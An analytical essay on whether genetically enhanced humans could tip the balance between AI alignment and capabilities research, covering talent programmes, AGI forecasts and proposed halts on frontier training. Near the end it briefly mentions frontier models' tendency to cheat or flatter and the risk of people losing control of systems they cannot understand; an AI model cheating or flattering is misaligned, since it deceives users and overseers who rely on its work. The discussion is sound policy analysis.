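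Benson-Tilsen accepts that very smart people can deceive themselves, but thinks this gets harder as a danger becomes more concrete. Few people, for example, jump off a roof because they believe they can fly. How concrete a danger feels depends partly on how well a person understands it. Anyone who knows how HIV spreads would pull their arm away from a needle just used on an infected person, even though they can't see the virus. Similarly, someone with a strong intuitive grasp of exponential growth may be frightened by the first thousand cases of a pandemic. Benson-Tilsen hopes smarter researchers would react to the prospect of superintelligence in the same way.

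He adds that their agreement would influence others. Capabilities researchers can now dismiss critics as no smarter than themselves or as ignorant about AI. That would be harder if there were many people who were obviously smarter and better informed, and nearly all of them said that nobody should build it. Capabilities researchers would then find it harder to stay motivated and recruit colleagues. This could happen even if many less gifted enhanced people went into capabilities research.

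Enhanced people who refuse to work on AI could also improve the balance, even if no more of them join alignment. Suppose 1,000 enhanced people would enter AI research, 10 of them in alignment. That 1% share is probably below break-even. If 900 of the others refused and became, for example, biologists, the alignment share among the remaining 100 would be 10%. Companies would fill the empty positions, but with less able people.

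Enhancement might also weaken the reasons for building superintelligence. Companies promise that it will cure diseases and produce abundant energy. Benson-Tilsen argues that if millions of human geniuses were already making progress on these problems, fewer people would want to risk building it.

He assumes that smart people who understand AI well will agree that it is extremely dangerous, but so far they haven't. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio have warned since 2023 that AI could lead to human extinction, while LeCun has dismissed the idea. Capabilities research has sped up since Hinton and Bengio spoke out, despite their expertise. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, even co-founded a political group that campaigns against candidates who favour regulating AI, according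 to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026).

Public warnings can still make a difference. Texas Public Radio credits Coxon's resignation with prompting Amodei and other chief executives to call for slower development, although companies had also disclosed alarming incidents that summer. If one resignation can contribute to that, a thousand by the world's most admired scientists might do much more. But they would have to be free to explain why they resigned. Mowshowitz says current employees, particularly at Anthropic, are discouraged from discussing extinction risk in public, mostly by cultural pressure.

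Enhanced people could also use their influence to persuade others to let them build AGI. Benson-Tilsen worries in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that always being the smartest people around might make them overconfident, and that society might trust them too much. If people tend to defer to a consensus of geniuses, the outcome depends on whether the consensus is right, and there are few ways to check that in alignment.

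### The very able people who already exist

A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* doubted that intelligence improves strategic competence much, because so few very able people work on the risk from AI. The commenter estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, and gave the mathematician Terence Tao as an example of someone who isn't trying to do anything about the problem. If the commenter is right, enhancement might leave humanity just as bad at strategy while creating more and harder strategic problems.

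The estimate of 11 million is too high, as another reader pointed out, because it assumes that the whole world has the same average score as the rich countries where psychologists standardised the tests. The commenter tried again with other assumptions:

| Assumption about average IQ | People with an IQ above 145 |
|---|---|
| 100 worldwide | 11 million |
| 90 worldwide | 1 million |
| Separate regional estimates, with 105 for East Asia | 7.5 million |
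| The same, with 104 for China | 6.9 million |
| The same, with 103 for China | 5.9 million |

None of these totals is very reliable, because small changes in an average greatly change the number of people far above it, and the averages themselves are doubtful. Many countries have no good data, and the reader who made the correction warned that Chinese results may come mainly from Shanghai and Beijing.

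The objection doesn't depend on them, though. Even if all 600 full-time researchers in the 2025 estimate had an IQ above 145, they would be only 0.06% of a group of one million. Counting people who work on AI policy would raise the figure, but not by enough to matter.

But this doesn't show that very able people favour capabilities over alignment, because nearly all of them work on neither. Suppose, using invented fractions, that a tenth of 50,000 capabilities researchers and a fifth of 600 alignment researchers have an IQ above 145. Alignment would then have 2.3% of the very able people in the two fields, compared with 1.2% of all researchers. Adding more such people in the same proportions would raise alignment's share of researchers, even though almost none of them would work on alignment.

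The objection is much stronger against the hope that smarter people would see the danger and act on it. Some very able people have presumably looked at the arguments and rejected them, and others may see no useful role for themselves. Supporters of enhancement can reply that the change they hope for happens only at IQs far above 145. That is possible, but Tao is an awkward example for them because he is about as far above 145 as anyone alive.

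Benson-Tilsen called it a good question and said he was still thinking it through. He expected to conclude that enhancement is still very valuable. He also thought the objection makes it more important to influence other traits, for instance through good parenting, and to improve the intellectual culture in which enhanced children would grow up. This is a large concession, because it means that raising intelligence may not be enough without these other changes. He makes a similar point in his article with the example of a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength, which would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control.

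*HIA and X-risk part 1* answers such objections more generally, arguing that if society directs its smartest people into dangerous work, that is a serious problem in itself, and solving it will take more brainpower. This is a fair point, but the people expected to solve the problem would face the same salaries and competition as everyone else, and they would have to resist those pressures before they could help change them.

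### How enhanced people might differ

Naturally gifted people are an imperfect guide, partly because enhanced people would grow up in a different society. The children in the American study reached adulthood around 1990, when almost nobody discussed the risk from AI. An enhanced child born in the 2030s would grow up with that risk as a major political issue. Mowshowitz cites a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. A child raised in that climate might see capabilities research as many people now see weapons research, as legal and well paid but hard to defend to friends.

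Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first parents to use a controversial technology like this may be more optimistic about technology, more sure of themselves and less concerned with social norms than most people. Their children could learn these attitudes and apply them to AI. Countries that allowed enhancement despite international pressure might also ignore international rules on AI.

Other people's reactions would also matter. Children who faced hostility because of how they were conceived might care less about what happens to society. But enhanced children might instead have an easier time than gifted children do now. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some clever children turn to AI because they are isolated or bullied, and AI is an ambitious project they can pursue without anyone's permission. He has no idea how common this is, and says it could be 4% or 40%. He thinks that enhanced children,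 with many more peers like themselves, might prefer doing science with other people to trying to build a machine scientist.

Large numbers of enhanced people could also make their choices less independent. Gifted people are now scattered across families, countries and professions, and careers in the American group ranged from surgery to the Marines. An early generation of enhanced people might know one another and follow the same few role models. Benson-Tilsen worries that most of them could go into AGI research together. If their role models worked on alignment, they might all work on it too.

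## Who could steer enhanced people toward safety work?

Enhancing only people who are already altruistic would be one way to get altruistic enhanced researchers. Benson-Tilsen rules this out by assuming that enhancement will be open to everyone. Anyone who wants more enhanced people in alignment would then have to influence them after their parents had chosen enhancement, and would compete with everyone else who wanted their help.

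### Choosing whom to enhance

Benson-Tilsen gives moral and practical reasons for his assumption in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He thinks anyone who invents an effective method has a strong, though not absolute, duty to share it. Withholding it would also cause a lot of justified conflict, which would make it hard to choose recipients at all. Parents already use embryo screening to lower their children's risk of disease. A rule that reserved the technology for future alignment researchers would deny this benefit to other families.

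*HIA and X-risk part 1* adds that restricting access could be dangerous, because a reckless minority could capture the technology, or the few people who had it could start ignoring rules that bind everyone else. If everyone can get it, the majority also becomes better at stopping dangerous behaviour. *Genomic emancipation* warns that people who use a technology in defiance of society tend to be unusually reckless or unethical, so a ban could leave enhancement to them.

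Choosing recipients by their values is not very promising with embryo selection or germline editing, because an embryo has no values and a programme could examine only the parents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it chose couples two standard deviations above average in altruism, and that their children on average kept 30% of that advantage. The children would average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. About 8% of them would be at least as altruistic as their parents, compared with 2.3% of all children, so selection would help, but most would still fall short of the programme's standard.

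Enhancement will probably go first to those who can afford it, whether or not they are altruistic. One critic of *New cause area* expects the first recipients to be a handful of children whose rich, driven parents have taught them from birth that they are superior, and doubts that they would use their talents to reduce existential risk. Another commenter proposed offering free enhancement to people who also accepted a moral upgrade, such as greater empathy, but admitted it was unclear who should define moral improvement. Nobody could offer such a moral upgrade for embryos today. Benson-Tilsen notes that personality is less heritable than intelligence and harder to change.

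### MIRI's hand-picked team

MIRI imagines a much more selective project. On the If Anyone Builds It website, it acknowledges that people in any group may put their own interests first, and that this matters far more if the group is creating superintelligence. MIRI thinks the problem is manageable if the people are visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence increases slowly, and they work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. It also grants that people can reasonably worry about a power grab.

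MIRI's first condition, visible altruism, requires a record of behaviour, so it suits adult enhancement, which Benson-Tilsen considers speculative. With enhanced children, the institution would have to wait for them to grow up and then hire the ones who had behaved well. This could work alongside open access, since the institution would choose whom to hire, not whom to enhance. But the enhanced people it rejected would look for other jobs. MIRI answers that the frontier developers should have shut down by then.

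MIRI doesn't say who would run the institution, and that could matter as much as the character of its researchers. Many physicists joined the atomic bomb project because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. In July 1945, after Germany's surrender, Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to bomb Japan unless it had refused publicly announced surrender terms. The petition never reached him. The scientists' objections had little effect because other people controlled the weapon. An alignment institution owned by one government or company would have the same weakness.

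### Parents, clinics and schools

Parents have the earliest influence. *The principle of genomic liberty*, published by the Berkeley Genomics Project, argues that parents should make the main decisions about a child's genome, with little state interference. It strongly protects "altruistic liberty", the right to make choices aimed at giving a child a life that would benefit others. Parents could use this right to try to have a kind or public-spirited child, but genetic scores predict personality poorly, and parents can't use them to select a child's career.

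Clinics and screening companies decide which choices to sell. In the discussion of *Genomic emancipation*, Benson-Tilsen favours letting clinicians and their professional bodies set many of the limits, and thinks clinics should refuse to make a child extremely obedient. Such limits could prevent the worst kinds of control, but they wouldn't produce more alignment researchers, because clinics sell what parents want and usually lose touch with children long before they choose a job.

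Parents can do more to steer a child after birth. *Bend it like Beckham!*, an article on genetic tests for athletic potential, describes a father who tested his nine-year-old daughter and planned to use the result to market her as an athlete. According to the article, most people accept even aggressive steering of this kind as part of a parent's role.

The results of raising a child to serve a cause are hard to predict. The philosopher James Mill began teaching his son, John Stuart, Greek at the age of three, as part of an education meant to prepare him to carry on utilitarian reform. At 20, the son asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted happened. He realised he wouldn't, and was depressed for months. He later became one of the most influential utilitarians, but he changed the doctrine considerably. In any case, most parents would have no particular reason to push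 a child toward alignment.

Teachers, neighbours and friends can influence which subjects a child finds interesting. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that American children who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors, often in the same narrow area of technology. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular area if they grew up around women who did, but not if they grew up around men who did. Regular contact with alignment researchers might similarly make gifted children more likely to go into alignment research.

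An interest in alignment can easily become an interest in building AI. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had spent much of his career warning about AI, had got many people interested in AGI and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but anyone who teaches brilliant teenagers about the danger of superintelligence risks making some of them want to build it.

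A less direct approach would be to treat gifted children better. Benson-Tilsen suspects that some are driven toward AI by isolation, bullying, and losing faith in society when they see adults ignore the rules they claim to follow. Better schools might prevent some of this without anyone recruiting children for a cause.

### Offering a career or assigning one

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. *Is selecting better than modifying?* explains his idea that adults hold some rights in trust for a child. The child can't exercise these rights yet, but adults can violate them in advance through irreversible decisions. Feinberg developed the idea in response to a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court exempted Amish children from a compulsory schooling law. *Pubertal Suppression for Transgender Youth* recounts that he thought the Amish were severely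 limiting their children's lives and careers. Parents who raised a child solely to do alignment research would be open to the same objection.

Joseph Millum, in *No right to an open future*, replies that there is no distinctive right to an open future, and that any justified claims made in its name rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights. *Genetic modification and genetic determinism* adds that changing a child's genes closes off futures only if genes largely determine how people live. This argument works fairly well for enhancement, since greater intelligence should give a child more options. It does not defend an upbringing designed to produce an alignment researcher, because an upbringing can close off other careers whatever the child's genes are.

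The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to parents choosing their children's traits before birth, which he saw as a new kind of power over children. In *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, Jonathan Pugh (2014) finds two arguments in Habermas's work. The first is that parents who choose a trait have a purpose in mind, which the child later experiences as an expectation. Children can argue with the way their parents raise them, but not with a decision made before they were born. If they want a different life, Habermas thought, enhancement would "tie down the person concerned to rejected but irreversible third party intentions". The second is that people can see themselves as authoring their own lives only if nobody designed how they began.

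Pugh doubts the second argument, partly because a mother's diet and health already affect a child before birth. Habermas also accepts gene therapy for extreme conditions, although it too replaces chance with somebody's decision. Supporters of enhancement answer the first argument by saying that intelligence and memory are useful in nearly any life, so choosing them doesn't commit a child to a particular one. Habermas asks how parents can know that high intelligence will benefit their child. Pugh replies that parents can't be certain that bedtime stories will benefit their child either, but he agrees that it would be deeply troubling if a child came to reject an irreversible trait.

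Benson-Tilsen replies to Habermas that parents must eventually tell children which genetic choices they made, and that if those children say a choice harmed them, society should usually restrict it for the next generation. This gives enhanced people a say over the technology, but the restrictions come too late to help the first ones who complain.

The argument that intelligence is useful in any life becomes weaker if people promote enhancement to solve alignment. A teenager who learned that donors had paid for her conception so that she could save the world would feel the kind of expectation that worried Habermas. Benson-Tilsen, who examines the history of such abuses in *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, tries to prevent this with a "motivational firewall". He says openly that AI risk is his reason for working on enhancement, but he doesn't want a supposed benefit to humanity to become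 an excuse for pressuring parents. The firewall protects families, but it also means he can't ask them to supply alignment researchers.

Offering someone a career in alignment avoids most of these objections if the person is old enough to judge the offer and can refuse it, or can leave later without too much hardship. A fellowship for graduates clearly meets this standard, but a childhood spent preparing for one job doesn't, even if the child never complains. Some state programmes for talented teenagers fall in between.

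### What happens to people in talent programmes

Israel's Talpiot programme, founded in 1979, trains gifted recruits to develop military technology. According to Dan Senor and Saul Singer's *Start-up Nation* (2009), the military invited about 2,000 of the country's best school students to apply each year. It tested them in physics and mathematics, then assessed the personality and aptitude of the 200 or so who passed. The few dozen it accepted studied for a degree while learning how each branch of the military worked. They then had to serve six more years, for a total of at least nine.

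Talpiot can require so much partly because Israel already conscripts most of its young people. Many graduates eventually leave for other work. Some founded the biotechnology company Compugen. Another graduate, Marius Nacht, co-founded the security company Check Point, and Elon Lindenstrauss, also a graduate, won a Fields Medal in mathematics.

Singapore's bonded scholarships recruit people into government without needing a military purpose. Its Public Service Commission pays for outstanding school-leavers to attend university, often abroad, and considers their character and interest in public service as well as their grades. In return, they work for the government for four to six years or pay compensation, and some stay much longer. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong and his predecessor, Lee Hsien Loong, both held government scholarships.

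A bond can keep people in a job without making them care about it. In 2015, a biologist serving a bond at Singapore's research agency, A*STAR, said publicly that her research no longer interested her but that leaving would cost too much. A reluctant researcher might still run useful experiments, but reluctance would do more damage in conceptual alignment research, where poor work is harder to spot. And even nine years is much shorter than the 25-year chunks of serial work in Soares's model.

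AI safety fellowships rarely require anything of fellows after they finish, yet most seem to stay in the field. In 2025, Ryan Kidd, co-director of the MATS fellowship, looked up nearly 300 people who had completed it before that year. About 80% were still working on AI safety and about 10% on capabilities. By comparison, an estimated 1% to 7% of AI researchers in general work on safety. But MATS mostly attracts people who already want to work on safety, so these figures are better evidence that it keeps people in the field than that it persuades people to enter it.

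Funders could extend this kind of help to enhanced graduates, but they can't outbid companies like Meta. With $100 million a year, a charity could pay 100 researchers $1 million each, but it could match Meta's reported offer to Matt Deitke for only one. The charity might do better to offer something companies rarely do, such as ten years of secure funding to work on one difficult problem that may never lead to a product.

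Employers have the most direct control, because they assign the work. An alignment nonprofit can promise that a job will stay focused on alignment. A safety team at a frontier developer can offer better models and more computing power, but the company can later ask a researcher on that team to work on something else.

### Rivals can recruit the same people

Almost all these methods would work for capabilities research too. Talpiot exists to give Israel a military advantage. A government that saw AI as the key to military power would probably direct enhanced teenagers into AI development, and could use the same tests, scholarships and years of service to do it. Benson-Tilsen adds that a regime willing to force enhancement on people might also force them to do AGI research.

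Even the prospect of enhanced people could speed up capabilities. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen suggests that developers might hurry to build AGI before enhanced competitors overtook them or enhanced opponents found a way to stop them. Governments might do the same if another country was developing enhancement and refusing to share it.

A commenter on *New cause area* feared that dictatorships would impose useful traits on their citizens, and that democracies would then feel forced to follow. Benson-Tilsen replied that such regimes could already force people to use IVF and embryo testing, but as far as he knows they don't. He thinks controlling reproduction would take mass violence, though he accepts that the temptation will grow as the methods improve.

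He wants a liberal democracy to develop the technology first. He also suggests international rules against forcing people to have children or to have particular personality traits. These rules would protect people from some of the worst abuses, but a state could obey them and still recruit enhanced adults for capabilities research.

### Enhanced people may be harder to persuade and check

Benson-Tilsen also worries that existing institutions would have less influence over enhanced people than over anyone else. Campaigners have developed their arguments about AI risk by talking to people of ordinary ability, and schools have learned to teach and support such people. Enhanced people might find the arguments unconvincing and the support useless. Supervisors might not understand enhanced researchers' work well enough to notice when those researchers were mistaken, overconfident or lying. Enhanced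 people might also hold society to a higher standard and decide that it needed drastic, reckless change.

Companies would face some of the same difficulties. Someone who sees through a weak argument for alignment should also see through a weak argument for building superintelligence. But companies depend less on argument, because they can also offer money and interesting problems.

Open access to enhancement should eventually help, because some enhanced people would become regulators and auditors who could understand the researchers' work. But they might arrive too late to oversee the first enhanced researchers, since people can do important research much younger than they typically run government agencies. Benson-Tilsen points out that John von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at about 20.

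## How do timing and a halt to frontier development change the comparison?

Benson-Tilsen also uses von Neumann's early start to estimate when enhanced children could begin to help. When a commenter on *New cause area* suggested 20 to 25 years after birth, he replied that 15 to 20 was possible. The methods for having such children aren't available yet, but in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, he guesses that laboratories with $200 million to $1 billion could develop strong ones within five to ten years. Counting from 2026, the methods would be ready between 2031 and 2036, and the first enhanced researchers would start work between 2046 and 2061.

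Even those dates may be optimistic, since Benson-Tilsen himself expects slow uptake and regulatory obstacles. Another commenter thought a slightly modified generation would have to reach adulthood safely before anyone tried larger changes, which the commenter estimated, as a wild guess, would take about 50 years. Methods for enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen expects them to take decades too without funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Each experiment on an adult brain could take months or years, and researchers have no equivalent of the large genetic datasets that guide embryo selection.

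AI research labour is already in use. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in capabilities, according to The Indian Express.

### How soon could AI do the research alone?

The answer depends on what counts as doing the research. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, forecast an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focused on a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so capable that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. It also forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", which would beat top experts at virtually every task.

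Zvi Mowshowitz gives his odds in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). Inc. Russia reports a new estimate for AGI from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, but not his definition of the term. Katja Grace and colleagues found a slower view among the 2,778 AI researchers they surveyed in 2023. They asked some when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation.

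| Milestone | Forecaster and date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Even odds by mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Even odds before 2029 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
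| AGI | Legg, November 2026 | 65% by 2028, up from 50% |
| Machines better than people at every task | Survey, 2023 | Even odds by 2047 |
| Full automation of every occupation | Survey, 2023 | Even odds by 2116 |

The survey is old, and its answers to two questions about almost the same ability are 69 years apart, which is a reason to distrust both. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast.

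The fastest forecasts are also unstable. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported barely changed dates and somewhat more confidence, thanks to better methods. Then METR published its findings on Anthropic, including a guess that AI had caused about 80% of the recent acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In August, even their most aggressive model gave a speedup that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Their simple extrapolations now point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they haven't worked out why the model was wrong. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, although she calls this extrapolation naive.

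These forecasts depend heavily on one company's results over about a year. METR itself says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI completes much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than such forecasts predict. Between June and October, the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's benchmark results had implied. But Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't published equally detailed data, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied.

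### If development continues

If AI can do all AI research by 2028, a child conceived today will still be a baby. Researchers enhanced before birth can affect the balance between alignment and capabilities only if advanced AI takes about 20 years or more.

Benson-Tilsen thinks this is likely enough to matter. He thinks it is a mistake to be more than 80% confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. In his view, today's systems get most of their skill from human examples, and people are still far better at forming new concepts. That view has become harder to defend since he wrote it. On 20 November, according to Inc. Russia, a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, that he had produced with Claude. The proof passed the main independent technical checks, though mathematicians have yet to work through it. It weakens any forecast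 that assumes AI can't do original work, though it doesn't show that Claude can form the concepts alignment needs.

In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen also argues that enhancement is worth speeding up even if AGI will probably come sooner. If enhanced people could end the danger in 40 years rather than 50, he estimates that existential risk would fall by "a percentage point or something". The reduction equals the chance that AGI would have arrived between those two dates. If AGI has the same chance p of arriving each year, that is

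(1 − p)⁴⁰ − (1 − p)⁵⁰

His *The benefit of intervening sooner* (2022) uses a more detailed model, which assumes that nobody can solve alignment in the first 20 years after an enhancement method exists. Enhanced people then have to complete ten steps in order, each taking two years on average. He calculated that if AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, having the method in 10 years rather than 20 lowers the risk by 3.2 percentage points. The table applies both calculations to other yearly chances.

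| Yearly chance of AGI | Even odds of AGI within | Danger ends in 40 years, not 50 | Method ready in 10 years, not 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 7.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 5.2 points | 3.2 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1.0 point | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01 points | 0.003 points |

If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, which is closer to the fast forecasts, speeding up enhancement achieves almost nothing. But a constant yearly chance doesn't account for the possibility that those forecasts are wrong about how AI develops. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving within 15 years, but if it doesn't, the chance is only 3% a year from then on. Ending the danger in 40 years rather than 50 would lower the risk by 2.5 percentage points. So someone who expects AGI soon can still find enhancement worthwhile if they seriously doubt their forecast.

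In the model, AGI is also certain to cause a catastrophe unless the plan succeeds. Benson-Tilsen says the results need to be scaled down by the chance of catastrophe. If that chance is one in four, every figure in the table falls to a quarter. He also calls it arguably optimistic to expect that enhanced people would very probably solve alignment within 50 years, and grants that speeding up the plan by five or ten years may be implausible.

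The most important assumption here is that enhancement doesn't affect when AGI arrives. Suppose enhanced people work for 20 years before they end the danger, and meanwhile raise the yearly chance of AGI from 5% to 7%. Ending the danger ten years sooner then lowers the risk by 3.4 percentage points instead of 5.2. In this model, faster capabilities research can reduce the benefit but never turn it into a loss, because the model assumes that only enhanced people can end the danger. If a treaty or today's alignment researchers might also have succeeded, enhancement could do more harm than good by bringing AGI closer.

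### If development stops

MIRI doesn't expect enhancement to work without a halt. *If Anyone Builds It* says that enhancement isn't a plan for surviving until 2028 or 2032 and can't "run alongside AI development". Even if today's AI helped doctors make people much smarter than Einstein, MIRI doubts those people could design a safe superintelligence under the pressure of an arms race. Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt, similarly describes Yudkowsky's plan as assuming that people have already delayed AGI, but that the delay is unstable and they still need a lasting solution.

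The halt would have to last decades. Benson-Tilsen estimates that developing the method would take five to ten years and that the children would need another 15 to 20 to grow up. The ten steps of alignment research would then take about 20 more, which makes 40 to 50 years in total. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal from October 2026 to stop companies training new frontier models for perhaps ten years. That might be long enough to develop the method, but the first enhanced children would still be infants when the halt ended. The governments of the United States and China have so far refused even to slow AI through regulation.

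Benson-Tilsen argues that work on enhancement should start before any halt. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, having it a year sooner is worth as much as making the halt a year longer. A halt during which nobody works on a solution only postpones the danger. MIRI objects to relying on enhancement during a race but not to the biological research itself, so its position is compatible with starting now. It also wants people to explore other ways to use the time a halt would provide.

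Enhanced people might help a halt last longer. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a page on MIRI's book site, argues that treaties, professional rules and social norms are hard problems that smarter people would have a better chance of solving. But enhanced people could also make a halt harder to maintain.

### Research that regulators can't see

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen contrasts Blue research, which searches for new kinds of AI, with Red research, which applies proven ideas on a huge scale. Red research needs large data centres, which inspectors can detect by their chips, electricity use and heat. Blue research needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation, so regulators would struggle to detect or even define it. He thinks Red research is more likely to trigger a sudden jump to superintelligence at any given time, while Blue research does more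 to bring AGI closer in the long run. The division is rough, but it implies that a halt would mainly stop Red research, while enhancement would probably speed up Blue research more than Red.

Suppose a treaty limits every training run to about a thousandth of the computing power needed to build dangerous AI today, and that new ideas halve that requirement every four years. After ten halvings, or 40 years, someone could build dangerous AI without exceeding the limit. Suppose also that enhanced people start work in year 20 and double the pace of Blue research. The last five halvings then take ten years instead of 20, so the treaty stops working in year 30. That leaves enhanced alignment researchers ten years to work, half the time Benson-Tilsen's ten steps require.

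Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would eventually have to restrict computers that people use for ordinary work. Benson-Tilsen also fears a tipping point at which researchers get better at evading the rules than regulators are at enforcing them, as has happened with taxes and pirated media.

But a halt would remove much of what draws talented people into capabilities research. With the frontier developers closed, nobody could offer an enhanced graduate $250 million to train models. Blue research would still attract people who like hard puzzles, but it would bring them little money or status if most people considered it dangerous. A halt could therefore raise the share of enhanced people who work on alignment, but the rest would be doing the research that is hardest to stop.

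Anthropic's six-week training delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November 2026, is a small example of the difference. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale internal research is continuing and that Amodei expects it to make up for part of the delay.

### What AI could still do during a halt

The October proposal would replace today's AI chips with ones designed only for inference. Companies would stop producing chips that can train frontier models. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers behind it, told Nautilus that the new chips would run existing models efficiently but would be of no practical use for training new ones.

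Alignment researchers could therefore keep using models such as GPT-6 Astra to read papers, write code and criticise arguments. They would also have years to learn where one model makes mistakes, instead of starting again with a new model every few months. But the agents that Chen and colleagues built tested each idea by training a small model, which inference-only chips couldn't do efficiently. A halt would have to exempt small training runs for such experiments to continue, and Blue researchers could use the same exemption.

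During a halt, the models would improve only through better software and instructions. Developers couldn't use further large-scale training to correct a frontier model's tendency to cheat or flatter. If the model was too weak for conceptual alignment research when the halt began, it would probably stay too weak. A later halt would leave researchers with a more useful model, but one that was more dangerous to build. Of the two routes, only enhancement would still be getting stronger, though it would contribute nothing for the first two decades.

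A partial halt could let AI-assisted alignment work continue. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. This is about half the month that Wehner suggested, and Anthropic could still use the new model for alignment immediately. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that society limit how far AI can exceed human intelligence, because people may lose control of systems they can no longer understand. If that limit depends on what people can understand, enhanced people might eventually be able to raise it safely.
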